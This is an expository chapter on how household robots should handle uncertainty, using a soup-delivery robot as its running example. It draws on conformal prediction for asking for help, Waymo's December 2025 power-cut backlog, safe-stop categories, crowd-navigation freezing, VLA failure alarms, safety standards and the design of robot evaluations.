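The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new situation is like the nine examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with theirs. It falls below the threshold only in the lowest two, so the robot keeps the correct option 80 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A poor model gives its correct options lower scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often.

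That 80 per cent is an average over all the sets of nine examples the designer might have collected. About one in five of those sets would give a threshold that keeps the correct option less than 70 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, chosen so that 99 per cent of sets that size would meet the target.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. Each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't independent examples. KnowNo treats each whole task as one example and gives it the lowest score among its correct steps. If that score passes the threshold, every correct step in the task does too.

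### How often KnowNo asked

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. Over 50 trials the robot completed 74 per cent of the tasks, close to the target of 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. It needed help on 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

A simpler method, which adds options until their combined score passes a set level, did about as well on the tasks but asked on 72 per cent of steps. KnowNo asked less often, but still asked in nearly every trial. Ren and colleagues chose these tasks to be ambiguous, and most requests at home would be clearer. Still, at KnowNo's rate per trial, a soup robot making three deliveries a day would interrupt someone on about 19 of its 21 deliveries a week.

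In an office kitchen, a wheeled robot with an arm picked the right plan in 87 per cent of trials, against a target of 85 per cent, and asked for help in 67 per cent of them. It completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guarantee covers only choosing the right step, and the robot can still fail to carry it out. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two answer letters, the robot would have asked for help in 86 per cent of cases. Planning success stayed at 87 per cent, as the guarantee intended, because people's help made up for the weaker model.

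Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions or apply the method more widely. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) give each robot in a team its own set of options, so a user can see which robot needs help. When a robot is unsure, the team first tries planning in a different order and asks a person only after several failures. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to leave fewer options above the threshold, which lowered the rate of help requests in its experiments.

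*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a VLM that checks a robot's possible actions before the robot moves. The software samples several actions, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. The VLM then chooses among the descriptions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also covers work that separates ambiguous requests from difficult tasks, and work that checks plans against explicit assumptions. Stating an assumption such as "the hallway is clear" would at least give the soup robot something to check.

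### When the home no longer matches the examples

KnowNo's planner takes a text description of the scene as input. Its guarantee assumes that this description covers the objects correctly, which Ren and colleagues name as their main limitation. If the description comes from a stale map, the planner can assign high confidence to a wrong action. Suppose the map lists one table in the bedroom, and someone has since brought in a second. The description includes only the first table, so there appears to be one sensible option. The model gives it a high score, and the robot acts without asking.

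The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose a stale map entry affected 5 per cent of the calibration examples. The robot keeps the correct option 92 per cent of the time when the map is right and 52 per cent of the time when it is stale, which averages out at the guaranteed 90 per cent. If the household then rearranges its furniture, so that stale entries affect 40 per cent of new requests, the robot keeps the correct option only 76 per cent of the time with the same threshold. Its error rate rises from 10 per cent to 24 per cent.

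Wang, He and Kantaros explicitly assume in their basic setup that the robots know every object's location and label in advance, and that nothing moves.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the owner's home, which would make them more relevant until the home changes. A designer could also set separate thresholds for rooms the robot has seen recently and rooms it hasn't. In the figures above, the robot would use a lower threshold for the old-map cases and ask more questions. Each threshold would need enough labelled examples, though, and labelling 400 took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

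Neither change lets KnowNo check a map. It asks which action the person wants, and Ren and colleagues did not cover cases where people tell the robot about its surroundings or make mistakes. When the robot is unsure about the hallway, it still needs the probability p from its map and sensors, and it should usually look before it asks.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, darkening many traffic lights and leading many of Waymo's driverless cars to ask for help at once. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and then wait for a reply.

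According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they worked in smaller power cuts. Its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, and the trouble came from some of those crossings, where the cars requested a check from a person.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests than normal, and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

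Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of Waymo's cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes cars held up by congestion and other drivers as well as those stopped at dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo later said its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

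*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the same day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, and found a Waymo car in the way.

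City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city said it couldn't use its records to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that most of the day's extra emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

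Waymo's account points to the backlog, since the cars could request help but not enough people were free to answer. This fits what Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025), that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the cars had lost mobile coverage and couldn't reach anyone.

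Waymo's main remedy was nevertheless a software change. The company can now mark a region as having a power cut and send that information to its cars, so that they act more decisively. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can step in sooner.

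Dropping the request for confirmation was reasonable if the cars were nearly always right about dark signals, and 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they were. But asking is useful only if the assistant sometimes says no, and outsiders can't tell how often assistants did. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office wrote to, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help.

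### Why simultaneous questions are different

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 questions a minute. If every car asks once an hour, 50 questions arrive each minute. The assistants would then be busy about a third of the time, and hardly any car would have to wait.

Suppose a power cut makes 800 cars ask a person for help within the same minute. Even if no other car in the fleet does, the last car waits nearly six minutes. If each car then drives for two minutes, reaches another dark signal and asks again, the queue never clears, and each car eventually waits about 3.2 minutes for every two minutes it drives.

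Removing the queue by hiring would take at least 160 assistants, up from 70. If the cars instead asked at only one dark signal in four, the original 70 could keep up with time to spare. These rates are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the details. A shared pool of staff can handle unrelated problems that come up at different times, but it copes badly when one event gives all the robots the same problem.

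The order in which staff answer requests matters too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor sorting of requests could cause delays that lead to further delays, beyond those caused by a shortage of staff. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the car at the front of a jam may free several more, while answering one in the middle frees none.

Household robots could meet the same problem without a power cut. On Christmas morning, thousands of hallways fill with boxes at about the same time. A software update might make every robot of one model uncertain about glass doors. If a company staffed for an average day, the most people would be waiting on the days when its robots were most uncertain.

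In a single home, usually one person answers the robot's questions, and their patience is limited. If the robot asks about the hallway whenever there is a 5 per cent chance of a blockage, the right answer is "clear" 19 times out of 20. The owner may soon start saying "clear" without checking, and the robot will treat that answer as evidence. After someone has rearranged a room, one question about the whole room is better than ten about separate pieces of furniture.

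### How to ask

A good question names what the robot is unsure about and lists the answers it can use. "Is there anything on the floor between the kitchen and the bedroom?" is better than "Can I proceed?" because the person can answer it without knowing how wide the robot is or how it brakes. KnowNo turns its remaining options into such a question, and the person can supply the right option if it is missing. A question about the map also needs "I don't know" among the answers, so that someone who hasn't left the bedroom all day doesn't have to guess.

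If the robot has a useful picture, it should send the picture with the time it was taken, so the person can judge from that instead of from memory. The robot should also store the person's answer with a time, because a "clear" from this morning goes out of date like any other map entry.

Timing matters more for the soup robot than for most robots, because it could end up waiting in the hallway with a hot bowl. If it asks while the soup is still heating, waiting for an answer adds almost no delay. It should also tell the person what it will do if nobody replies, such as "If I don't hear from you in two minutes, I'll leave the soup in the kitchen." Several robotaxi companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars have a similar default, and typically pull off the road if they can't reach an assistant in time.

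If nobody answers, the robot should do what it would have done if it couldn't ask. With the earlier costs and a 40 per cent chance of a blockage, that means going to look, which has an expected cost of 14.2, compared with 20 for stopping and 24 for carrying on. The robot shouldn't treat silence as permission, because it can't tell whether the person is asleep or has checked the hallway and seen no problem.

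Waymo's assistants answer specific requests and don't watch the cars continuously, and each car's software determines whether to use the advice. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its operators can also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour. About half of Waymo's assistants work outside the United States, which matters for privacy because, the senator's office warned, foreign rather than US data-protection rules may apply to them.

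A picture from a household robot is more sensitive than one of a street, since it may show someone in bed or the medicines on their shelf. The robot should therefore ask the people in the house first, and contact a remote operator only if the owner has already agreed to it. For the hallway question, it could send only a picture of the strip of floor in front of it, or an outline from the depth camera. Either would show whether something is in the way without showing who is at home.

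## Stopping safely

If nobody answers and another look won't settle the question, the soup robot may have to stop. The earlier comparison used the same penalty of 20 for every stop. In practice, the penalty depends on where the robot stops, what it is holding and how long it stays there.

### Four kinds of stop

In a brief pause, the robot stands still for a few seconds and continues by itself once the way is clear. In a protective stop, a safety function detects a hazard and halts the robot. The robot keeps its place in the task but shouldn't move until a check shows that the hazard has gone. A safe state is a condition the robot can hold without endangering anyone, and reaching it may take more movement. Abandoning the task means giving up the goal.

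| Kind of stop | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief pause | Someone crosses the hallway | The robot sees that the way is clear |
| Protective stop | The robot's bumper touches something | A check that the hazard has gone |
| Safe state | The robot puts the bowl on the hallway shelf and parks beside it | A decision to resume or give up |
| Abandoned task | The robot leaves the soup in the kitchen and tells its owner | A new instruction |

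A robot can abandon a delivery while still holding a hot bowl in a doorway, so giving up the task doesn't by itself make anyone safer.

Machine designers also classify stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has braked, then cuts it, and a category 2 stop brakes the machine and leaves the power on. If the soup robot's arm has no brakes, a category 0 stop could let the arm sag and tip the bowl. A category 2 stop keeps the bowl level, but only while the motors and their software work.

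### When in doubt, stop

"When in doubt, stop" is good advice if three things are true:

1. The robot notices the doubt in time.
2. Stopping removes the danger.
3. Waiting costs little.

All three usually hold for a small floor-cleaning robot. They can fail for a robot that is tall, carries something hot or works where people need to get past.

A robot gets no warning to stop if its map wrongly marks a patch of floor as free and the tray hides that patch from the camera. A warning can also come too late. The soup robot needs about 0.5 m to stop from 0.57 m/s, so if the warning comes half a second before contact, when the obstacle is less than 0.3 m away, the robot will hit it.

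Stopping can also be dangerous. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it falls if a stop cuts the power. If its weight is concentrated 0.9 m above the floor and it is leaning by one degree when the power goes, it hits the floor in about 1.6 seconds, assuming it topples like a stiff pole. It should therefore sit or kneel before switching off, which makes a category 1 stop more suitable than a category 0 stop.

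If a robot is holding hot soup over a child, standing still prolongs the danger. The robot should move the bowl sideways, over space that its camera shows is clear, and then lower it onto a surface. If the arm speeds up and slows down at 0.5 m/s², gently enough to keep the soup in the bowl, moving it half a metre takes two seconds. An emergency stop that freezes the arm would prevent this movement, so the designer has to decide in advance which faults are serious enough to justify freezing it.

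A stationary robot can also be a hazard to people who are moving. Engineers call a robot passively safe if it is always at rest by the time anything hits it. Such a robot could still stop just past a blind corner, where someone could walk straight into the bowl. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave people enough room to avoid it. Someone who walks at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.8 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 m to stop travels about 1.3 m before stopping, so the soup robot should stop at least that far from the corner.

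### The cost of waiting

A robot that stops in a fire exit could trap people during a fire, especially if its wheels lock when the power is off. A designer can mark exits on the map as places where the robot must not stop, and let people release the wheels and push it away. But the markings may not help if the robot stops because it has lost its position, so it also needs a way to recognise a doorway from its current view.

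Waiting is also a bigger problem if nobody comes to restart the robot. Suppose the only person at home is ill in bed, and the robot has 200 watt-hours of charge left and uses 40 watts to stand with its arm raised. It can hold the bowl for five hours before the arm loses power, but it should put the bowl down long before then and keep enough charge to reach its charging station. The soup does become less dangerous as it cools. If it starts at 75 °C in a 21 °C room and the difference halves every half hour, it will be at 48 °C after 30 minutes, though by then it may not be worth delivering.

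How long the robot expects to wait determines whether it should first move somewhere better. Let h be the risk per minute of staying where it is, s the risk per minute in a refuge, and m the risk of the move itself. Moving is safer if the wait will last longer than

m / (h − s)

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance per minute that someone will knock the bowl if the robot waits in a doorway, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it waits in an alcove. If driving to the alcove has a 1 per cent chance of causing a spill, the robot should move there for any wait longer than about 32 seconds. It can pause in the doorway while someone passes, but it should go to the alcove before waiting two minutes for an answer to a question.

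### What Spot does when it loses contact

Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes a choice between stopping and moving when the company's robot Spot loses contact with its operator. By default, Spot sits down and powers off. Sitting first keeps it from falling when the power goes. But if Spot is somewhere people can't enter, nobody can fetch or restart it.

The AutoReturn service instead walks Spot back along its recent path, which may bring it back into communication range. The operator has to enable the service, and it works only for whoever was driving at the time. If Spot hasn't regained contact by the end of the return, it sits down and powers off as usual.

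The return depends on an old record of the route. Boston Dynamics warns that if something now blocks the path, Spot may end up in a worse place than where it started. If it gets trapped, it may keep trying until its battery runs low, then sit down and power off. It may also be walking among people with nobody supervising it.

Two settings limit these risks. One is a maximum straight-line distance from the point where the return began, so Spot can walk further than that on a winding path. The other is the emergency-stop timeout, which makes Spot sit down and power off even during a return. The company recommends keeping both as low as possible, but a low timeout can stop Spot before it regains contact. At 0.5 m/s, for example, a 20-second timeout allows at most 10 m of walking.

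Sitting down is a sensible default where people can reach the robot. Returning makes more sense where they can't, if the route is recent and nobody is likely to be on it. A household robot that can navigate by itself may not need to do either when the Wi-Fi drops, because it can still finish the delivery.

### The freezing robot problem

A pause is useful only if the robot eventually moves again. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive moves.

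Part of the cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose someone is walking towards the robot down the middle of a hallway 2 m wide. The robot knows their sideways position with a standard deviation of 10 cm and their sideways speed with one of 0.3 m/s. After t seconds, the standard deviation of their sideways position is

√(0.1² + (0.3t)²) metres

The band with a 95 per cent chance of containing the person reaches both walls after about 1.7 seconds. A planner that must avoid that band finds no way past, even though the person will occupy only about half a metre of the hallway.

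Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that more accurate predictions aren't enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it may have no gap to pass through, even if it forecasts each person's path perfectly. People make room for each other, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't take advantage of that.

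Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, write the probability of a set of paths as

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × p(person 2's path) × …

The factor ψ makes near-collisions unlikely. For every pair at every moment, it includes the term

1 − α exp(−d/(2h²))

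where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and then repeats the calculation. Sets in which everyone shifts a little can score well, so the robot may head for a gap that people haven't made yet.

The researchers tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. They did 488 runs with several planners and human drivers. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. This happened in 63 per cent of runs with a planner that did not account for cooperation, and in 19 per cent with the best cooperative planner. Under the non-cooperative planner, the robot often crept along the walls,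 so excessive caution led to risky movement as well as delay.

A simpler planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe by design, but it stopped making progress above about 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planners consistently failed too. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which Trautman and colleagues say probably influenced the crowd. Overhead cameras tracked the people, and a household robot wouldn't have that view.

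### Freezing in a hallway

The main limit of this remedy is that it depends on people making room. It doesn't help when an object such as a laundry basket is in the way, and a small child or someone using a walking frame may not move in time.

A robot with an old map can also stay still when nothing is in its way. Suppose its route passes ten places, each with a 1 per cent chance of being blocked. The chance that at least one is blocked is nearly 10 per cent. If the robot sets off only when that chance is below 1 per cent, it will never start. It can avoid this by checking each place as it comes into view and moving slowly enough to stop in time.

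Crowds also make it harder for a robot to work out where it is. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that people can hide all the landmarks a robot needs, so it may get lost as it edges forward. *HiCrowd* (2026) reduces freezing by having the robot follow people who are going its way, which is more useful in a station than in a home. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many studies don't report tests at controlled densities, so it is unclear how far such results carry over to denser crowds.

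People may welcome a robot's short stop but be puzzled by a long one. *Look Further* (2026), which studies robots in residential buildings, cites an experiment in which people rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour, and passing quickly as the least. But Trautman and colleagues observed that people can't easily tell whether a stationary robot is switched off or waiting for them. A light or a spoken "please go ahead" would help. To avoid a standoff, the robot in *Look Further* starts adjusting its path when the person is still 8 m away.

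### Failure alarms for robots without a map

Some robots have no explicit map to check for stale entries. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. If someone has moved a bowl since the VLA was trained, there may be no record of its old position to compare with the new one, so the robot needs some other signal that it should stop.

*SAFE* (2025) looks for that signal inside the model. At each step, the software reads the VLA's last-layer features, the numbers from which the model produces its next movements. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these features into a failure score. This adds less than a millisecond per step. If the score passes a threshold, the robot can stop, back up or ask for help. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs, so it limits the rate of false alarms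 but not of missed failures.

In simulation, the two versions of SAFE had average ROC-AUCs of about 77 and 78 per cent on tasks not used to train the detector. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The best earlier method reached 74 per cent.

This measure doesn't show whether the warning comes in time. It uses the highest score from the whole run, so a score that rises only after the soup has spilled counts as much as one that rises beforehand. *SAFE* also compares when its alarms went off with when people judged that a run had failed, and some alarms came earlier. But in the two failed runs it shows from a real robot arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

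False alarms matter too, because most household trips should succeed. Suppose a robot fails on 5 per cent of its trips, and its alarm goes off on 60 per cent of the failed trips and 10 per cent of the successful ones. Over 100 trips, it would average 3 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. The robot should therefore pause and look when the alarm goes off, before giving up.

### Alarms in unfamiliar conditions

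A home can easily differ from the conditions in which the designers set the alarm's threshold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with changes such as clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. For their own version, they add distracting objects or rephrase the instruction, run the VLA again, and use the new runs to train the detector and set its threshold.

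The table compares the F1 scores of both methods, averaged over a range of thresholds, with those of an alarm that goes off on every run. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are VLAs.

| VLA and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

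SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every setting. But with π0 on the real robot, raising an alarm on every run still gave the highest F1, 0.73. That score implies that about 58 per cent of those runs failed, and constant alarms score well when failures are that common. A robot that stopped at every one of these alarms would never finish a task, but the comparison shows that both detectors missed many failures.

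Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUCs of 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST, using π0 on the real robot. These figures aren't comparable with SAFE's original 78 per cent. Raising an alarm on every run scores 0 in their table instead of the usual 0.5, so their calculation seems to cover only part of the curve.

The improvement depends on designers anticipating the right changes, and the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee when conditions differ in other ways. The experiments used robot arms handling objects, so they don't show how well such an alarm would work for a robot driving down a changed hallway.

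### Earlier and better-timed alarms

One reason for badly timed alarms is that SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows examples where this makes the alarm too early or too late. Its detector first learns from signs of trouble in the VLA's planned movements, such as freezing, erratic motion or inconsistent successive plans. People then mark the moment of failure only in the runs where the detector's predictions are least certain.

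Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train the detector without labelling individual steps. They train it to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than any moment of a successful one, and to keep scores higher after the sharpest rise than before it. Its alarms came close to the moment when people judged that the failure began. It was also 13.1 percentage points more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model, and over 2,000 times faster.

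Collecting failed runs to train an alarm can be dangerous when the robot is carrying something hot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that needs no failures for training. It goes off if the VLA's internal features are unlike those in its training data, or if its successive plans keep conflicting. The alarm scored 1.00, a perfect score, on a kitchen task with one VLA, but only 0.63 on a cup task with another. Some of that gap may come from differences in how often the robots failed, which affects this score.

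None of these alarms provides a way to stop the robot safely. If the VLA is failing while the robot holds a bowl, the robot shouldn't rely on it to put the bowl down. A separate, simpler controller should hold the bowl level and lower it onto a surface that the depth camera shows is clear.

### What the safety standards require

*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO 13482) covers service robots for personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026. ISO had registered the final draft of a second edition for formal approval in July 2025 but had not yet published it.

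ISO 13482 starts from a risk assessment, so the right way to stop depends on the robot and its job. The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 treats a power failure or shutdown as a possible hazard in itself. It also covers restarting, instability while carrying a load, autonomous decisions, and localisation and navigation. For most hazards, it deals with inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. For the soup robot, an arm that holds its position without power would therefore come before a manual warning people to stand clear.

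Industrial robots have separate standards, including ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). An ISO working draft describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes or limits public access, while people of any age or ability may use service robots. A factory can therefore rely on trained staff to deal with a stopped machine, but a household often can't.

The general machinery standard IEC 60204-1 requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1, so the power must eventually go off. A robot that needs power to stay upright or hold a bowl must therefore reach a safe position first, or have brakes or supports that work without power. Under ISO 13850, another general machinery standard, resetting the emergency stop may allow someone to restart the machine but must not restart it by itself.

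### When to start again

A robot can end a brief pause by itself, but after an emergency stop a person has to restart it. In every case, it should move only if these conditions hold:

1. New observations show that the reason for stopping has gone.
2. The robot has confirmed its position, since someone may have pushed it aside.
3. It has updated its map and made a new plan.
4. People nearby can tell that it is about to move, and are out of its way.
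5. The task is still worth doing.

Waiting does not by itself meet the first condition. Someone crossing the hallway will probably be gone in a few seconds, but a laundry basket that stays for half a day on average has a 99 per cent chance of still being there ten minutes later. The robot should pause for the person and look for another route around the basket.

The robot also needs stronger evidence to start again than to keep going. With the earlier figures, it stops when the chance of a blockage is above 0.70 and starts again only when it is below 0.135. If the chance is 0.70 and the camera then shows a clear floor, the chance falls to about 0.20, which is still too high. A second clear view from a different position lowers it to about 0.03, and the robot can go. The gap between the two thresholds also keeps a flickering detector from making the robot start and stop repeatedly while it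 carries a full bowl.

If the robot stops three times on one trip for the same reason, it should take the soup back to the kitchen, provided the way back is clear, and tell its owner what was in the way.

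## Testing whether a robot stops, looks and asks at the right times

If a test counts only deliveries, the soup robot gets credit for driving down the hallway without checking when, by luck, nobody has left a basket there. Counting only accidents doesn't work either, because a robot that never leaves the kitchen never spills anything.

### Success by luck and safety by inaction

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with a safe way to finish and a tempting unsafe one. In one task, the arm must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. If the arm grabs the can without first moving the bottle, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success check still passes because the can is on the plate. Four robot-control models reached the goal in 34 per cent of runs but did so safely in only 10 per cent of all runs, so about 71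 per cent of their successes were unsafe.

One of the four, GR00T, left the fewest hazards behind at the end of a task, but it completed only 11 per cent of the tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that it rarely got far enough to leave a hazard. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore also reports an engagement rate, the share of runs in which the robot touched anything relevant to the task.

A robot can also reach the right answer without looking. *ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 250 tasks in simulated buildings, such as counting the mugs in a home. To pass, a model had to be right and make the required observations, which for the mug task included opening the cupboard with a mug in it. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 34 per cent of tasks but passed only 19 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven models, was right on 73 per cent and passed 69 per cent. People who tried 100 of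 the tasks were never right without making the required observations.

Not all of that gap was luck. About half of the cases came from a task in which the model had to find two landmarks and then report the direction of its starting point. It could work out the direction from position readings it already had, so when it skipped the landmarks, it broke the instructions but wasn't guessing. A test for the soup robot should require only observations the robot needs, such as a view of each patch of floor shortly before it drives over it.

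### Measures to report together

Suppose two robots each make 100 soup deliveries. On 20 of these deliveries, a basket is in the hallway with room to steer around it, and on the other 80 nothing has changed. An uninterrupted trip takes two minutes. The results are invented, but they show how much a success rate can leave out.

| Measure | What to count | Bold robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|---|
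| Success | Full bowls delivered, out of 100 | 94 | 94 |
| Missed changes | Baskets the robot failed to notice, out of 20 | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | Unchanged trips on which it reported a change, out of 80 | 2 | 24 |
| Delay before reacting | Average time from a basket coming into view to braking or steering | 1.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Harm | Collisions that spilled soup | 6 | 0 |
| Needless stops | Stops when carrying on would have been safe | 2 | 30 |
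| Questions per hour | Questions divided by hours of operation | 0.6 | 9 |
| Time lost | Average delay per trip | 3 s | 40 s |

The two robots each failed six times, the bold one by hitting a basket and the cautious one by giving up in a clear hallway. With the penalties used earlier (60 for a collision, 20 for giving up and 6 for a question), their totals are nearly equal, at 372 for the bold robot and 360 for the cautious one. If the soup is hot enough to double the penalty for a collision, the bold robot's total rises to 732. Reporting the measures separately lets a household apply its own penalties.

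A robot can detect a change correctly and still respond poorly by stopping when it doesn't need to. For example, it might notice that someone has turned the living-room sofa round, then stop in the hallway to ask about it. In six of its 30 needless stops, the cautious robot had correctly detected a basket but could have steered round it.

Whether the delay is short enough depends on the time available. A robot that takes 1.5 seconds to react is quick enough if the basket comes into view 5 m away, but too slow if the basket appears at a blind corner. The tester should also record how much distance the robot had left to stop in when it reacted.

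Harm can also come after the robot has finished its task. Luo and colleagues kept each simulation running for five more seconds to catch objects that slid or fell. A soup test should do the same after the robot puts the bowl on the bedside table.

The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) proposes an intervention rate, the share of time steps a robot spends stopped or asking for help, and recommends reporting it alongside success. The rate is easy to calculate, but it is the same for one two-minute stop as for 24 five-second stops, which people may find very different. Counting the stops and timing each one avoids this problem.

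How a robot moves also matters. In a simulated packing task in *RoboEval* (2025), two control models succeeded in 54 and 48 per cent of runs, too close to tell apart. But one moved with four times as much jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), which would be a serious fault in a robot carrying soup. *SPECOLA* (2026) cites a similar complaint by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, that success rates are little help in judging how well a robot carried out a task or why it failed.

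### A matched test, step by step

A fair test compares what the robot does after a change with what it does in the same situation without the change.

1. Let the robot map the hallway with its own software, and save the map. Start every trial from a copy, so that nothing it learns in one trial affects the next.
2. Shut the robot in the kitchen and toss a coin to decide whether to make the change. If the coin says no, carry the basket into the hallway anyway and take it out again, so that noise and waiting time don't give the answer away.
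3. Record the truth without using the robot's sensors, for example with a tape measure and a ceiling camera.
4. Give the robot its task. Log what its cameras saw, how likely it thought a blockage was, and what it did at each moment. Keep someone nearby with an emergency stop.
5. Run the matching trial with the same map, starting point and lighting, but the opposite outcome of the coin toss.
6. Score both runs against a list of acceptable responses written before testing began.

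Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this kind of pairing in *LIBERO-MAX* to test, in simulation, changes that happen during a task. They ran 8,000 pairs with each of 14 models that control a robot arm. Both runs in a pair replayed identical movements until something, such as the target's position, changed in one of them. The change lowered the success rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model.

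These figures can't be interpreted without the unchanged runs. The model with the smallest fall succeeded in only 26 per cent of unchanged runs, so its success rate could not fall far, and the change still cut it by more than half. Tang and colleagues also ran their warehouse errands with and without the blocked passage. The robot with no history succeeded in 10 per cent of errands with the passage blocked and only about 22 per cent with it open, so most of its failures did not come from failing to adapt to the blockage.

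Pairing also makes chance easier to rule out. Suppose the soup robot does 100 pairs. In 12 of them it succeeds only when nothing has changed, and in 2 only when something has. The other 86 pairs end the same way, so they don't show which condition is harder. If the change made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time.

A real robot can't repeat its movements exactly, so a tester has to check that the two runs match. Shrote and colleagues compared a real robot's detections with objects present and with them removed. They checked the robot's positions before looking at the detection results, and one of the eight was outside their tolerance for heading. They decided to keep it without knowing whether it would help or hurt their case, and found that leaving it out would not have changed their conclusion.

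The robot must also not see the change being made. One group of tasks in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) moves objects, but the agent's history records each object both before and after the move. This is a useful test of whether the agent keeps its records up to date, but it doesn't test whether the agent notices that a record became outdated while it was away.

### What to change

A test that always puts a basket in the middle of the hallway mostly measures how well the robot detects baskets. The tester should vary the type of change, whether it matters to the task, how easily the robot can see it and when it happens. This table gives a starting set of tests for the soup robot.

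| What happens out of the robot's sight | Right response | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
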